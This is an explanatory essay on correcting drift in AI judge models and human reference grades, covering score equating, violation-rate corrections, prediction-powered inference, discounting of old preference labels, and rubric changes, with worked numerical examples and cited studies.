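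Even private anchors can become outdated as the policy's answers change. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* avoids this by using fresh human-labelled samples each week, with the same mix of categories so that weeks are comparable. During a large online trial, the judge stayed within the range of the human raters every week, including on newly added titles. But fresh samples can't replace fixed anchors, because a changed result could come from the judge, the new texts or the people who labelled those texts.

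A developer can combine the two by replacing only part of the anchor set at a time. If a quarter of the anchors are due for replacement, the current judge scores both the old and new ones before the developer removes the old ones. The remaining three quarters let the developer compare scores from before and after the change, and the new anchors get baseline scores from a judge whose severity the developer has just measured. The new anchors' reference grades still come from people whose standards may have changed since the first set was graded.

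## Correcting scores and rewards, and the limits of human reference grades

When an anchor set shows that a grader has drifted, the developer has to decide what to do with the grader's scores and any reward model trained on its labels. A correction can bring scores back to the reference graders' standard on average, but it can't make individual grades accurate, and any error in the reference grades carries over into the corrected scores.

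### Correcting scores on a scale

Sunkavalli tested three corrections on the Portuguese essays. He repeatedly drew 100 essays as anchors, used their human scores to fit the corrections for each judge, and applied them to 400 other essays. A mean offset shifts all of a judge's scores by their average gap from the human scores. Linear equating also stretches or shrinks the scores by a constant factor. Equipercentile mapping replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score at the same percentile.

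The errors below are averages over the twelve judges, on the 1,000-point scale. The last two columns give shares of all essays for Nova Lite, a severe judge, with a pass mark of 600.

| Correction | Typical error | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile mapping | 178 | 14% | 14% |

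Ten anchors were enough to bring the offset's error down to 167, so the other 90 added little. The difference between the offset and linear equating could be due to chance. After either correction, Nova Lite still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark.

Sunkavalli's figures suggest that equipercentile mapping did poorly because it gives the judges' scores the same spread as the human scores, a simpler explanation than the overfitting to which he attributes the result. The judges' scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.52, and the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points. Any correction that matches the spread of the human scores therefore has an expected error of 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.52)), or about 176 points, however many anchors the developer uses. The best straight line has a lower expected error of 180 × √(1 − 0.52²), or about 154 points, because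 it pulls scores towards the average.

Equipercentile mapping gave the correct overall pass rate for Nova Lite because its false fails and false passes balanced, while the other two corrections left the rate six points too high. This advantage is not reflected in the typical error. A developer who publishes the share of acceptable answers might therefore prefer equipercentile mapping, but one who acts on individual scores would do better with the straight line.

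#### What an offset leaves behind

Suppose a judge gives two essays 500 and 600, and people give them 650 and 550. The judge is 50 points too harsh on average. Adding 50 to both scores fixes the average, but each score is still 100 points off and the essays are still in the wrong order. No single adjustment can correct both scores, because the judge scored one essay too low and the other too high.

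Sunkavalli's variance estimates attribute only about a sixth of the squared error that remains after correcting for the offset to one judge's specific disagreement and run-to-run noise, although he describes the remaining error as judge-specific disagreement. The rest is a gap between the judges as a group and the human scores, so switching to another judge would help little. Part of that gap may be error in the human scores.

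Judges can also be harsher on good essays than on weak ones, as they were in two of the four English tasks. On the Portuguese essays, they scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below. Some of this difference is an artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that people marked too low by chance.

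Offsets work much better for trends. Calibrating each version separately on 100 essays reduced the false 133-point decline between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to 0.1 points on average, and to within 13 points in 95% of trials.

### Correcting a violation rate

For pass/fail grades, the developer needs two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The observed rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

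observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 8% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.90. If its specificity is 0.95, the true violation rate is 0.03 / 0.85, or 3.5%. If its specificity is 0.97, the true rate is 0.05 / 0.87, or 5.7%. When violations are rare, a small error in the specificity changes the corrected rate substantially, because nearly all the answers are acceptable and any of them could be falsely flagged.

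*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both of the judge's error rates. In the example with a specificity of 0.95, suppose the judge has graded 10,000 answers and people have labelled 100 violations and 200 acceptable answers to measure its errors. The 95% interval for the true violation rate is then about 0% to 7%. With 2,000 labelled acceptable answers instead of 200, it narrows to between 2.3% and 4.8%. By the paper's variance formula, the best mix for narrowing the interval is about 20 acceptable answers for every violation.

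A developer with a limited number of human labels could also skip the judge and estimate the violation rate from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% when half of the answers are violations, and above about 96% when 5% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on the easier AlpacaEval.

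#### Old error rates after a version change

The correction stays valid if the policy produces more or fewer violations, because sensitivity and specificity describe the judge's behaviour on each type of answer, but it fails if the judge changes. If the true violation rate stays at 5.7% while a new version of the judge raises specificity from 0.95 to 0.97, the observed rate falls from 9.9% to 8.0%. A developer who still uses the old specificity would report a fall from 5.7% to 3.5%. Estimating the old specificity from a larger calibration set would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

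Safety certification has the same weakness. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They calculate the share of answers the judge would flag at that limit, then lower this cut-off to allow for uncertainty about the judge's errors. For a 5% limit and the judge with a specificity of 0.95, the cut-off before lowering is 9.25%. If the judge's error rates are estimated from the 100 violations and 200 acceptable answers above, the model passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 6.8% of its answers. A model with 8% of its answers flagged would fail, although its corrected failure rate is 3.5%. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be about 8.8% and the same model would pass.

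Feng and colleagues guarantee a limit on the chance of certifying an unsafe model, but only for the judge that the developer calibrated. If a new version of that judge is more lenient, an unsafe model could pass much more often than the limit allows.

### Combining a few human labels with many judge scores

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the judge's error rates. The judge grades every answer, people grade a random sample, and the developer adjusts the judge's overall result by the average difference in that sample:

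estimate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 8.0% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 500 of them, the judge flags 8.4% and people flag 5.6%. Subtracting the 2.8-point difference from 8.0% gives a corrected estimate of 5.2%. If the developer draws a new sample each month and has both people and the current judge grade it, a change in the judge shifts its rates on the sample and the full set by about the same amount, so the change mostly cancels out. The confidence interval may widen if the judge now disagrees with people more often, but the estimate will still be centred on the rate people would flag.

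Reusing the sample removes this protection. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased if the labelled answers differ in quality from the current ones, even when the judge hasn't changed. Their example judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If only a quarter of the labelled answers were correct, a model that is right half the time would appear to be right 40% of the time.

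*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which prediction-powered methods are more precise than the error-rate correction. For drift, however, the age of the labels matters more than the choice between the two methods.

#### Confident estimates with the wrong sign

A calibration based on one model's answers may also fail on another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where an answer key gives their true accuracy. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the difference estimated with Mistral Large as the judge.

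| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate correction, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Prediction-powered, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse because it divides by J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A J of 0.85 magnifies a mismatch in the error rates 1.2 times, and a J of 0.2 magnifies it five times. Mistral's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so Mistral could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Separate calibration gave the correct direction of the difference, but its interval still excluded the true value.

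Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, both with intervals. That would have given a warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the difference in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind there, when it was really 0.3 points ahead. Two checkpoints trained months apart can differ as much as two models, so the same checks make sense when measuring a trend over time.

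#### Checking whether a calibration still holds

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, turn this into a routine test. The developer fits a curve that predicts trusted labels from judge scores. For each new policy or time period, the developer uses a small sample with trusted labels to check whether the average prediction error is still zero. If it isn't, the developer recalibrates or stops reporting absolute scores for that policy or period.

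The experiment tested this on 4,961 prompts answered by five model configurations. Nominal 95% intervals based on raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs, while intervals that allowed for calibration error did so about 95% of the time. The original calibration held for three of the other configurations. It failed for one deliberately made unhelpful, whose answers were 0.31 worse than predicted. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment supports the statistical method but doesn't show that the calibrated scores match human opinion.

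*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that combines a few fresh labels with many predicted ones and that a developer can check continuously. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound on a system's error rate rises too far above its starting level. It works only if the fresh labels are trustworthy, and labels from a judge model, like those in Li's live test, may not be.

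### Correcting a learned reward

Subtracting an offset doesn't correct preference labels, because a constant change in severity already cancels out within each comparison. The developer has to deal with the labels that raters would now reverse. The most direct remedy is to have current raters relabel old pairs, then retrain the reward model and the policy.

Relabelling a random sample of the old pairs can show whether relabelling all of them is worth the cost. Raters should also relabel some recent pairs, to measure how often labels change through noise alone. If 24% of the old labels change and 22% of the recent ones do, relabelling everything would achieve little. If the changes beyond the noise rate are mostly in answers about medicines, the developer can relabel only the old pairs on that topic.

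If the developer knows which feature raters now weigh differently, they can keep the old labels by adding a time term to the Bradley–Terry model.

#### Discounting old labels

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, give recent labels more weight. They change direct preference optimization by multiplying each pair's contribution to the training loss by

γ^(age of the label)

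where γ is between 0 and 1, and the newest labels have an age of zero. With γ = 0.95, a label that is 20 time steps old counts for 36% of a new one, and a label that is 50 steps old counts for 8%.

To test this, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on datasets with simulated drift over 100 time steps. In one dataset, the reward model PairRM supplied the labels up to a change point, and another, ArmoRM, supplied them afterwards. They also varied the share of pairs on which the two models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. They measured how often the trained policy agreed with the newest standard on held-out pairs.

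Discounting helped most when the standard changed late and reversed most labels, with gains of up to about 20 percentage points over ordinary training. When preferences changed gradually, the gains were about 10 points. Adding the date to the prompt made no meaningful difference. When the standard didn't change, discounting did about as well as ordinary training.

These drifts were far larger than any in the records of human raters. When the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, discounting was no better than ordinary training. In some experiments, Son and colleagues also set γ using the date of the change, which a developer may not know. A developer who did know it could relabel or drop the affected pairs.

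#### When discarding old labels is a mistake

Old labels reduce noise even if they are slightly out of date. Suppose a developer has 1,000 old labels and 200 new ones on the same kind of choice, and raters are about evenly split. The new labels alone give a preference rate with a standard error of 3.5 points. Pooling all the labels cuts this to 1.4 points but adds a bias equal to five sixths of the amount the rate has drifted. The pooled estimate is closer to the current rate on average unless the rate has drifted by more than about 3.9 points.

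Discounting has a similar drawback. Over 100 equal time steps, γ = 0.95 leaves about as much information as 39 steps of equally weighted labels. In a simpler simulation by Son and colleagues, final accuracy was about the same for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9, although training took longer with smaller values. That simulation had new labels at every step, but rare safety topics may not. If a developer collected all its labels on poisons in one early project, discounting by age would remove nearly all their influence, even if the standard for poisons had never changed.

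Giving recent labels more weight also assumes that the recent standard is the right one. If the latest raters were tired or came from a careless vendor, discounting older labels would amplify the latest raters' mistakes. Anchor grades can help determine whether the recent standard is right, as long as they are sound.

### Raters who learn from the model they check

Human reference grades can drift for the same reasons as other human grades. In the repeated survey by Zhang and colleagues, for example, ratings of an unchanged research idea were so unstable that an apparent improvement in AI ideas may not have been real. Working with AI could also shift many graders' standards in the same direction.

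In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad. The first group answered "sad" 53% of the time, and an AI trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. A new group then judged each array, saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

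Participants changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed. More importantly, the first answers they gave, before seeing the AI's response to that array, also changed. The share of "sad" answers rose from 49.9% before they worked with the AI to 56.3% while they did, and reached 61.4% in the last block. Working with other people's answers did not have this effect, and an accurate AI improved people's judgement.

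A rater who works beside a judge model for months might likewise apply the model's preferences to answers the model has never graded. Hiding the model's verdicts on anchor answers would not undo this. But judging ambiguous faces after a brief glimpse is very different from carefully reading a chatbot's answer, and nobody has shown that preference raters shift by a similar amount.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a task closer to AI grading. They had 410 crowd workers label quotes from community conversations by theme, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. The suggestions didn't make workers faster, but did make them more confident in most conditions. Workers often adopted the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the correct answers, the language model's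 measured performance rose significantly.

Ordinary quality checks might not reveal the influence of AI suggestions, since workers who saw them failed about as many comprehension questions as those who didn't. The suggestions may even have improved the labels, which can't be checked against an answer key because the task is so subjective. But the labels can no longer serve as an independent test of the model. If raters would agree with a judge on 70% of answers without seeing its suggestions, and adopt its grade in a third of the remaining cases when they do see them, measured agreement rises to 80% even though the judge hasn't changed. Some reference graders should therefore work without AI suggestions, both on the anchors and in their other grading.

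### Work that people cannot grade reliably

All these corrections treat the human grade as the truth. When people make systematic mistakes, a correction can make a good judge's estimate less accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain a violation, and reference graders catch 40 of them and wrongly flag 19 acceptable answers, so they report a violation rate of 5.9%. A perfect judge flags 5.0%, but measured against these graders it appears to have a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 99%. The error-rate correction then changes its accurate 5.0% to the human figure of 5.9%.

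If human reference grades are biased, collecting more of them makes the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. A developer can instead build some anchors from cases where the correct verdict doesn't depend on a rater's opinion, such as a program with a planted security flaw or a problem with a recorded answer. Fiedler could identify the estimates with the wrong sign only because the benchmark had an answer key. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than those a capable model produces, so a grader that finds them may still miss the others. Many judgements, such as whether a warning is too cautious, have no answer key.

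### Frozen and updated standards

Old grades can become wrong when the grading rules change. If a developer decides that every answer about medicines must name a maximum dose, an anchor answer without one should now fail. A judge that follows the new rule will seem harsher when compared with the old grades, and correcting its scores to match them would undo the rule change.

Keeping the old standard makes results comparable over time. It also prevents a developer from relaxing the rules and reporting the result as progress. But there are also strong reasons to update the standard. People often discover requirements while grading, and new products bring harms that the first rubric didn't cover. A policy trained on an outdated standard will learn outdated behaviour, however consistently the graders apply it.

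Training and reporting don't have to use the same standard. A developer can train on the current rubric and, whenever the rubric changes, grade at least two models under both the old and new versions. The violation rates below are invented.

| | Old standard | New standard |
|---|---|---|
| January model | 4% | 8% |
| June model | 3% | 6% |

The full table shows an improvement under both standards, but a reader who had only January's original score and June's new one would think the violation rate had risen from 4% to 6%. The trend could also depend on the standard. If the June model had a violation rate of 10% under the new standard, it would have improved under the old standard but worsened under the new one, and a single trend line could not show both changes.

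Keeping both standards doubles the number of reference grades, from 900 to 1,800 if there are 300 anchors and three graders for each. Every further revision adds another 900 unless the developer retires an old standard. Raters who switch between rubrics may also start to blend them. Separate teams would avoid this, but differences between the teams would then be hard to tell from differences between the rubrics.

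Raters can change how they interpret a rubric even when its wording stays the same. In June, for example, they may read "a clear warning" more strictly than they did in January. Saved January grades preserve the original interpretation, but only for the answers graded then. A frozen judge model can grade new answers, but it may never have applied the rubric the way January's raters did.
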